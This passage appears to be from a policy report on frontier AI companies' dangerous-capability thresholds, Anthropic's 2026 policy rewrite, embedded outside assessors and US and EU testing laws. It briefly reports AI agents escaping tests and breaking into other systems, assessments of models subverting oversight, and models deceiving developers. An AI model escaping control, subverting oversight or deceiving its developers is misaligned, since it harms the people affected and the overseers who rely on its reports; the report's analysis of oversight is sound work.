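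In May, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks. By 18 August it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clause may be changed or removed.

### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic also had an escape clause from the beginning, and Williams and Freund trace how it became broader. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have pressed the US government to regulate.

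Before it rewrote its policy in February 2026, Anthropic promised strong safeguards for future models but could weaken them if rivals did not keep up. It now promises less, but will do more if its rivals do or if it is clearly ahead. The rewrite turned the most demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing a model's weights, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also dropped the implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, but it did not weaken any protection already in place.

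Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic adds in the policy that "this situation has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a forecast of its rivals' behaviour, and it did not claim that any rival had taken advantage of its 2025 declaration.

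An appendix sets out what Anthropic promises in three scenarios. They are given here as they stand in the version of July 2026.

| Scenario | What Anthropic would need to know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed while the lead lasts |
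| Competitors have strong safety measures | There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

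A "highly capable" model has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a finding about biological weapons alone would not trigger either promise to delay. For a highly capable model, the argument that risk is contained must also cover catastrophic misuse by users. Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections for known weapons whatever its rivals do.

The promise to match competitors is a conditional strategy, which can solve a prisoner's dilemma when the players meet repeatedly. Suppose the two developers play the game at every new model, and each declares as long as the other has always done so. A developer that stays silent once gains 1 at that release (4 instead of 3), but both are silent from then on, so it loses 1 at every later release (2 instead of 3). Declaring is therefore the better choice unless the developer cares less about all its future releases together than about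 the present one.

This works only if each developer notices when the other has hidden something. Karnofsky acknowledges that Anthropic finds it very hard to know the state of its competitors' safeguards and, to a significant extent, even what their models can do, especially models used only internally. He describes the appendix as a signal of intentions and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

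The appendix also leaves out the most worrying case, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one rival has a highly capable model with poor safeguards. One such rival is enough to release Anthropic from the promise to match, because the evidence has to cover every competitor. A rival with good safeguards could have the same effect if it publishes nothing about them.

In that case Anthropic can go ahead, but it must explain its decision. If it believes the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk and justifies its decision partly by its own small share, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how this affected the decision. If the comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in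 absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other models. This rule is useful because it stops Anthropic from citing its competitors' risk as a reason not to report its own.

### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

In 2023, Anthropic hoped that declarations would build agreement about the danger. It now says they did so only to a limited extent. It blames a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests cannot establish whether the risk is low or high. Some other companies have since added classifiers similar to Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons.

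Karnofsky's defence of the rewrite includes the most direct evidence that burdensome thresholds distort findings. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached one of the higher thresholds would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky writes that this could have been extremely damaging to the company with little visible public benefit, and that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. He had some reason to emphasise the problem, since it supports a change he had spent a year promoting, but it is also an uncomfortable admission for a policy lead to make about his own employer.

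The pressure on Anthropic came from the consequences it had attached to its own thresholds. Rivals mattered because they would probably have continued development during a pause. This fits the original game, in which developers have a reason not to declare even before any rival has declared.

Karnofsky argues that assessments will be more honest if a bad result does not automatically trigger drastic measures. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports, which describe the level of risk but do not have to show that the company has met a fixed standard. In the game, milder consequences make honesty less of a sacrifice but also less beneficial. If a declaration triggers safeguards half as strong, it might lower the declarer's payoff by 0.5 and raise the rival's by 1. The declarer then gives up only 0.5 by being honest, but two honest companies get 2.5 each instead of 3, because each declaration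 reduces the danger less.

He also rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the present situation, because some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. That alone doesn't rule out a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to take advantage of the other. His point is stronger if those companies would also prefer a race to an industry-wide slowdown. In the game, such a company would get less than 2 when both declare, so no promise to reciprocate could persuade it to declare.

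Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real and view the rewrite fairly positively. They think that keeping the old promise and then using the escape clause would have been worse, because it would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. Their objections are mostly about what other people will conclude. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report in which a developer admits to unacceptable risk but justifies release anyway will not cause the same alarm. They also say that if Anthropic believes only collective action can work, it should push harder for regulation.

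They also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Since then, Meta adopted its stricter wording and Google added its lower tracked levels, both in April 2026, but xAI published a framework in June without its earlier numerical limits. None of these changes has a documented link to Anthropic's rewrite.

A long comment under Karnofsky's post is harsher and regards the rewrite as a broken promise. The commenter reports that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. Karnofsky writes in the post that the policy always allowed revision, but he accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding. The competitor clauses, which promise to match rivals' safeguards, can influence those rivals only if they believe the promise, and they have now seen Anthropic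 replace a stronger one before it came due.

### Imitation or simultaneous progress

Anthropic declared in May 2025, OpenAI in July, Google in August and Meta in April 2026. This sequence is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the fourth premise, that one company's honest declaration keeps the rest from declaring.

All four companies were improving their models at the same time, so they may simply have reached similar levels of ability within the same year. The sequence might also suggest that declarations encourage other developers to make their own.

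| Declaration | Evidence that ability explains it | Evidence of imitation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2025 | OpenAI had already written in April that its models were close to High | On most tests the declared model barely beat o3, which OpenAI had cleared a month before Anthropic's declaration |
| Google, August 2025 | Deep Think beat earlier Gemini models on every biology and chemistry question set that Google reported | Google also used the formula "cannot rule out", within about three months of Anthropic |
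| Meta, April 2026 | Muse Spark's virology score was nearly twice Llama 4's | Meta first replaced a definition that its model might not have met |

OpenAI's case is the most informative because its test scores changed so little between its two decisions that something else must have influenced the committee. Anthropic's declaration came between those decisions, but so did new evidence from specialists and from tests that required searching the literature. The timing also suggests that OpenAI wasn't simply imitating Anthropic, since their declarations were only about eight weeks apart and the required safeguards take a lot of work. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic had to build classifiers into production systems, handle complaints and requests for exemptions, and get partner companies to run the same protections. OpenAI probably started work on its own safeguards before May, as its framework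 requires when a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

Google's behaviour is the hardest to explain as imitation. It withdrew its doubt about Deep Think in November 2025 and did not declare that Gemini 3 Pro had crossed a threshold, although Anthropic and OpenAI were maintaining their safeguards. A company mainly following its rivals would have had little reason to act differently from them.

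All four companies that declared had policies with a capability level that a model could reach, and the companies that did not declare had no such policy. Ability alone can't explain who declared. xAI released Grok 4 in the same month as OpenAI's declaration and declared nothing, even though the model's virology scores were far above the human experts'. The main Chinese developers did not declare either.

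Those policies show better evidence of imitation. Anthropic published the first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. OpenAI's framework says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's policy partly informed its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. Most plausibly, companies copied the structure, and each then declared when its own models became good enough for the structure to require it. Anthropic's declaration may have brought the later ones forward by a few weeks or months, or made "cannot rule out" acceptable to say. Four cases are too few to measure an effect of that size.

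The second sequence, on hacking, is less clear. OpenAI first rated a model High for hacking capability in February 2026. Five months later, Meta reported that it could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 had crossed its own cyber threshold. Google continued to report only alerts. Anthropic's rewritten policy, also published that February, no longer mentioned cyber operations, which the old policy had kept under "active assessment". Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removal and suggest that Anthropic may have decided such attacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Of the three rivals, only Meta made a finding comparable to OpenAI's. This is consistent with a weaker version of the premise, that companies use the discretion they have over their thresholds, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's rating made any rival more reluctant to report crossing one.

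### How rivals responded to Astra

OpenAI's finding about Astra was a harder test, because the company responded by slowing down as well as adding safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported the pause in work on the model the day OpenAI announced it. In February, Karnofsky had written that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of this kind of policy. OpenAI did at least something close to that in August, though it was also responding to the attack on Hugging Face.

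Karnofsky had also expected that if Anthropic paused alone, it would look deluded and spur its competitors on. OpenAI's rivals reacted differently, at least in public. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on 12 September, eleven days after OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development, within nine hours of one another. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on AI companies, including his own, to slow down.

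The Astra finding may have contributed to this, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The companies had also just been through a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Those incidents made the danger unambiguous, which Anthropic's biology declaration had not done.

Endorsing a slowdown is also much easier than carrying one out. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, pointed to other forces still pushing for acceleration, and EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* raised the possibility of a strategic retreat. The companies that are ahead have the most to gain from a joint slowdown, because they would keep their lead.

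Anthropic later made a larger sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that by 30 November the company had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. A company that saw OpenAI's difficulties only as an opportunity would probably not have done this. But the delay came almost three months after the Astra finding, so the evidence that OpenAI's declaration caused it is weak.

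No rival appears to have raised the rating of one of its own models because of Astra. Anthropic and xAI could not have done so under their policies, since Anthropic has no cyber threshold and xAI has no defined capability level. Google has a cyber threshold and could have made a comparable finding if its evidence supported one. The differences between the policies therefore limited which companies could make a similar declaration, even among those that agreed with OpenAI about the danger.

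There is no public sign that any company has invoked a competitor clause to weaken its safeguards. For OpenAI, that absence is fairly good evidence that it has not done so, because its clause requires a public acknowledgement. Anthropic replaced its old escape clause without having used it. Karnofsky considered keeping the clause until it was needed, but he feared that using it would teach other developers that they could scrap such commitments as soon as it was inconvenient to keep them.

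Rivals' conduct can still influence a developer's safeguards even if no one invokes a clause. OpenAI's committee considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this affected the decision.

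## Common thresholds and outside assessors

A company can respond to its rivals' findings only if it can see them. Companies and evaluators could make those findings easier to see without new laws. They could agree on what counts as dangerous, let outsiders check their findings, or accept common limits. A good remedy would put developers at a disadvantage for staying silent, reduce the disadvantages of reporting honestly, and reach developers who do not volunteer. The last is the hardest because voluntary schemes mostly attract companies that already publish findings.

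### Shared definitions

Developers have made some progress towards a common definition of dangerous hacking ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes two thresholds on which the industry body's members broadly agree. A model reaches one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out a whole attack by itself.

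This leaves a lot of room for disagreement. Companies set their thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help from a model, and the Forum acknowledges that each developer must judge for itself what these words mean. Its members have also not agreed on how much evidence is needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which combination of tests would provide it.

Companies also use the same label for different abilities. Suppose a model helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major software flaws, but cannot work alone. It would be Critical under Microsoft's policy but at most High under OpenAI's, which requires a Critical model to be able to act largely by itself. Even the agreement on which dangers to include did not last. The Forum listed Anthropic's description of dangerous cyber capability as it stood in January 2026, but in February Anthropic published a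 rewritten policy that had no such description.

The Forum's comparison covers six member companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) but not xAI or any Chinese developer. Shared definitions would therefore mainly help companies that are already fairly open. If these companies all used one threshold, a declaration would be harder to dismiss as the result of an unusually strict policy, and customers could ask the other companies how their models compared.

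Developers could avoid some of the vague wording by using a real model as the standard. The Forum suggests comparing new models with a reference model to check for material changes in general capability. For biology, the reference could be Claude Opus 4, the first model for which a developer could not rule out a dangerous level of capability. Every developer would report whether its own model did as well on the same tests. The reference would stay fixed, unlike the moving comparison xAI used for Grok 4.20. The tests would have to be hard enough to show a difference, and Anthropic would have to let testers use Opus 4 without safeguards.

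### A common set of tests

Shared definitions don't help outsiders much if every company reports different tests. The Forum lists nine public tests that its members have cited for cyber capability. Seven of them had been cited by only one company each, and the other two by three companies each. One of those two, SWE-bench Verified, measures ordinary software repair. The list is incomplete, but it gives outsiders no way to compare all six companies.

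A common set of tests would need fixed conditions as well as fixed questions. Testers would switch off refusals and give every model the same tools, number of attempts and computing budget. Otherwise a developer could get a reassuring score by putting less effort into the testing. Some questions would have to stay secret, because a model may have seen the public ones in training. Someone other than the developers would need to hold the secret questions.

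Developers would then report the results on a fixed form, with a row for every test and a finding for every threshold. A workable version could allow these entries:

| Entry | What the developer must add | What a reader can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Version tested, tools, number of attempts | How the model compares with others on that test |
| Not run | The reason | Little about the model, though skipping a cheap test looks bad |
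| Withheld | The reason, and who outside the company has seen the result | The result exists, and may be unfavourable |
| Finding | "Below", "cannot rule out" or "reached", with the threshold's wording | Whether the developer has made a declaration |

A required table of dangerous-capability tests would have let readers see quickly what xAI had disclosed about Grok 4. At the launch in July 2025, xAI would have had to write "withheld" beside the tests that its adviser said it had run. In August, it could have replaced some of those entries with its high virology scores. It would have marked the nuclear weapons row "not run". The findings would have stayed blank because xAI had not defined a capability level.

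In the earlier disclosure example, half of the developers had tested their models, and about 41% of those could stay silent and be mistaken for developers with no results. The form prevents this, because a developer with a result cannot honestly write "not run". The developer could lie, but that is riskier than saying nothing, since any employee who had seen the result could expose the lie.

Standard tests would also make it cheaper to prove a result. Suppose, as before, that a developer's penalty is a quarter of the danger observers attribute to its model. If a common set of tests cut the cost of proof from 0.1 to 0.02, the share of developers staying silent would fall from 80% to 16%. This saving applies only to quick tests, because a laboratory trial with human participants would remain expensive.

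A developer can refuse to fill in the form, or, if it expects a bad result, skip the test and truthfully report that it did. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the more basic problem that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could verify. Cotra was writing about loss of control over AI, where the science is less mature than in biology, but the point also applies to claims of "significant" uplift, which an auditor can't check unless they are made precisely.

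### Assessors inside companies

Outside testers have often seen only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded assessor works inside the company, where it can examine training records and question staff. It can also vouch for evidence that the company won't publish.

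Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company cannot veto the team's conclusions.

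A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research laboratory) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). Two of them have published detailed terms, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

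| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, including how far AI speeds up its research | Whether models try to subvert oversight | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests work |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | Selected models and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
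| Who publishes | METR | Apollo Research, in two reports | Transluce, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Company's power over the text | Can require some redactions | Can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Sees the report first and can request redactions |

OpenAI's terms, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also bar Apollo Research from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Apollo Research can disclose any refusal to confirm. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, but it could also postpone bad news about a model's capabilities until after its release.

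In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators employee-level access. Transluce says it does not have this, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. The narrow scope of the assessments matters at least as much for threshold findings. OpenAI's assessors will begin with alignment and safeguards, and none of their announced projects assesses whether a model has reached the High or Critical threshold for weapons or hacking.

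### Whether an assessor can declare a threshold reached

METR has come closest to making a declaration about another organisation's model. Anthropic wrote in an August 2026 risk report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Its threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but judged it "plausible" that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

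The disagreement was partly about how Anthropic had presented its uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If no outsider had read both versions, the public would have had only the more reassuring one.

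If a developer had called a crossing plausible, that would have been a precautionary declaration. METR's judgement isn't one, because only a company's own leaders can make a finding under Anthropic's or OpenAI's policy. An outside assessor can publish an opinion and embarrass the company, but it can't trigger safeguards. METR published its opinion almost four months after the date it concerned.

A company could give the opinion more force by promising to treat a threshold as reached whenever a named assessor cannot rule that out. No frontier developer appears to have made this promise. Such a promise would remove the discretion Holden Karnofsky described when he wrote about the pressure to find that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities. The company would still choose the assessor and could later withdraw the promise, though only publicly.

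The terms on publication would need to change too. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If an assessor working under the same rule had examined Astra in August 2026, it could not have published a finding until OpenAI released the model on 3 September. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development, so this is exactly when an outside finding would be most useful. (Transluce will give its full report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can see what the public can't.)

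### How far outsiders can trust an assessor

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to give its main conclusions about risk and to report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Brinsa, most of METR's team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Readers can't tell from the public evidence whether they would have reached the same view.

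Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect information that could speed up other developers. When a British parliamentary committee asked about them, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". With an embedded assessor, the public therefore relies less on the company's word and more on the assessor's.

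Critics doubt that METR deserves that trust. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic socially, and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. These conflicts are real, but METR has contradicted Anthropic on a sensitive point and does not rely only on what the company publishes. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February risk report, drew on a version that included five passages redacted from the public one, and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

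Payment is another possible conflict of interest. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). With pooled funding, a company could not punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding by hiring another. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

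Embedded assessment can make it easier for a developer to be honest, because it can prove something without publishing its secrets. But it does little to get other developers to report, and it may even add to the disadvantage of being open. Anthropic invited METR in and received a public judgement that it might have crossed a threshold, a risk that a company avoids by inviting nobody. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers an exercise whose four participants, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have all published their own capability thresholds.

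### Tests that need no invitation

Anyone can test a model that is on sale or available for download. Government testers and the security company Irregular could assess Kimi K3 because Moonshot had released its weights. Such tests cover developers who don't volunteer for assessment, and developers gain less from withholding results when someone else publishes their own. If an independent organisation filled in the common form for every major new model, readers could see the organisation's scores beside the entries the developer left blank.

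Outside assessment works best for open-weight models, because testers can train away the refusals and measure the ability underneath. A closed model's refusals can hide its ability, so outsiders could complete the form more fully for Moonshot's open-weight models than for xAI's closed ones. Access is not an obstacle when a model can be downloaded, but Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

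Uninvited testers, however, can test a model only after its release. They cannot examine one that its developer uses only internally, and by the time they find a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, people already have copies. They also cannot make a declaration on behalf of a developer with no threshold, though they could report that its model performs as well as one that another company has declared. The developer's customers and government could then at least ask about that comparison.

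There appears to be no documented case of a customer, insurer or investor requiring a developer's threshold findings before doing business with it. Published results from tests run without the developer's invitation would make such a demand easier, because a buyer could ask why the developer had reported nothing itself.

### Common limits on capability

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). This would address the problem of one company slowing down while its rivals continue, because every participant would face the same requirement at each limit.

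OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring progress towards the limits by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. The measure is attractive because a computer can calculate it, so no committee has to decide what "significant" means. OpenAI had already released figures for its own models, and Mowshowitz called the release an excellent sign.

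Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. These are serious objections. A company could make its model slightly less confident, so that correct words got a probability of one in ten. Its perplexity would rise to 10, but its first choice of word would stay the same, and so would many of its answers. Reinforcement learning could also make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

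Perplexity is a particularly poor substitute for a threshold on biological weapons. Removing dangerous biology from the training data could make a model much safer while barely changing its average score on general text. Companies might use perplexity to decide when to run more expensive tests, but they would still need those tests to determine whether a model had crossed the threshold. They would also have to standardize the text and the way each model divides it into pieces for the scores to be comparable.

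### Antitrust law

Agreements of this kind carry a legal risk in the United States. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders in effect made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. The allegation is unproven, but a company's lawyers may now advise against even a modest joint commitment.

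Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. The argument for a waiver is that companies may avoid useful talks for fear of being sued, because they can't easily tell in advance which discussions a court would accept, and a successful plaintiff can collect triple damages. A waiver would also let companies make promises together that would put any one of them at too great a disadvantage if it kept them alone.

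But an agreement to slow down can protect the leading companies from competition, whatever its purpose. Subscribers would wait longer for better products, and smaller developers might face requirements that the leaders had designed. Altman said safety work need not wait for a waiver. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce also opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, November 2026). Guidance could clarify which talks are legally safe without protecting a cartel.

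The seriousness of the obstacle depends on what the companies want to agree on. American courts generally treat competitors' agreements to restrict what they sell more harshly than shared technical standards. A common limit on capability is closer to such a restriction, so the case for a waiver is stronger there. Common definitions and a reporting form are closer to technical standards, provided that each company still decides for itself when to release a model and at what price. A company could also adopt the form on its own and publish its results now, since there would be no agreement to challenge.

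## Laws on testing, reporting and release

A developer can turn down an outside assessor, but it has to obey the law wherever it does business. A law can require a developer to publish a policy on dangerous capabilities, test its models, report the results, and keep a model off the market unless the model meets a threshold that someone else has set.

Each of these duties leaves a gap on its own. xAI has published a policy, but it contains no capability level, so xAI has nothing to declare. A developer that must report its results but doesn't have to test has a reason not to test. One that must do both can still judge the results by its own definition of "significant" help. Only a threshold set by someone other than the developer prevents this, and none of the American or European laws below sets one.

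| Law | Publish a policy | Test | Report results | Meet an outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Yes | Only as the developer's own policy provides | Public summary at release | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes, "in detail" | As in California | As in California | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (policy and audits from January 2028) | Yes, with a yearly outside audit | As in California | As in California, but machine-readable | No |
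| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Full text to the regulator, public summary where necessary | Yes, before release | Full report to the regulator | No fixed level, though the European Commission can restrict a model's sale |

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these large developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they approach ten subjects, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities. With each new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of the risk assessments they made under the framework and of the results.

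A developer therefore has to publish its results even if it finds nothing. If the law had been in force in July 2025 and Grok 4 was above the computing limit, xAI could not have launched the model without publishing any results. But the duty covers only assessments made under the developer's own framework. If the framework doesn't include a test of nuclear knowledge, the developer can leave out both the test and the summary.

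The law exempts risks from information that is publicly available in similar form, but only if the source is "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't claim this exemption by showing that a rival's model gives the same answers.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but crossing a capability threshold does not count as one. An incident requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's finding that Astra might have reached the Critical level would not have qualified. Large developers must also send a state office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, but the office keeps these confidential. OpenAI announced its finding within a day, but another company could have waited weeks and told only the state.

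The computing limit may be the law's biggest weakness. In his 4 December reply on perplexity, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Kaplan counted the same stages of training as the law does, Anthropic owes no report under SB 53 for those models, however dangerous they are. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a less open company with equally efficient training could legally report nothing. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether the state should update the definition that sets this limit.

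Legislators had considered a stronger bill. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) lists what they gave up to meet opponents' concerns, including independent audits from 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a court could have overruled a developer's judgement that its model was safe enough. The amendment removed that prohibition. It replaced the earlier text with one much closer to California's, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align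 More Closely with California* explains.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from California's law in some ways. It requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles thresholds and to report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A large developer must also have a current disclosure statement on file with a state office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement identifies the company's owners and contacts, and the office can require other information, which might one day include test results.

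Illinois requires the audits that California dropped, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it is the only one of the three states to do so. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

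The auditor checks compliance, including whether the company followed its own framework. If the framework requires a trial with human participants before the company concludes that a model is below the threshold, the auditor can report that the company skipped the trial. The auditor cannot declare the threshold crossed or replace it with a lower one. But the same section of the law prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could arguably also question a company's conclusion that a model is below the threshold if the company's own tests contradicted it.

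### Whether enforcing a company's own policy rewards vagueness

All three states can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Suppose one company promises a laboratory trial with beginners before every release, and another promises "appropriate evaluations". If both skip the trial to meet a launch date, only the first has clearly broken the law.

So these laws reward a vague policy, at least on paper. California's lawmakers found that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the bill set no specific standards for disclosures and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks. On that reading, a company could comply by explaining that it uses no capability thresholds, though a stricter court might hold that the law presupposes that developers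 have them.

The reward is small if only the state fine is at stake. At sales of $50 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. A precise promise can be more expensive in other lawsuits, such as California's suit against OpenAI, which partly concerns its safety promises. A developer can also abandon a promise that has become inconvenient. It has 30 days to publish and justify a material change to its framework, so the public might learn of the change only after the launch.

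Policy changes since January 2026 have been mixed. xAI dropped its numerical limits, which would be consistent with the law rewarding vagueness, but nothing shows that the law was the reason. Meta and Google made their policies stricter. New York's requirement of detail may discourage vagueness, depending on how much detail its officials insist on.

### The EU's duty to test

The EU's AI Act goes further because it requires testing. Article 55 obliges companies to evaluate general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and to reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter sets out what a signatory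 does before release:

1. It defines levels of capability, called risk tiers, for each major danger. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. It tests the model, including a version with as few safeguards as possible, and tries at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as a likely attacker would. The Code suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most tests.
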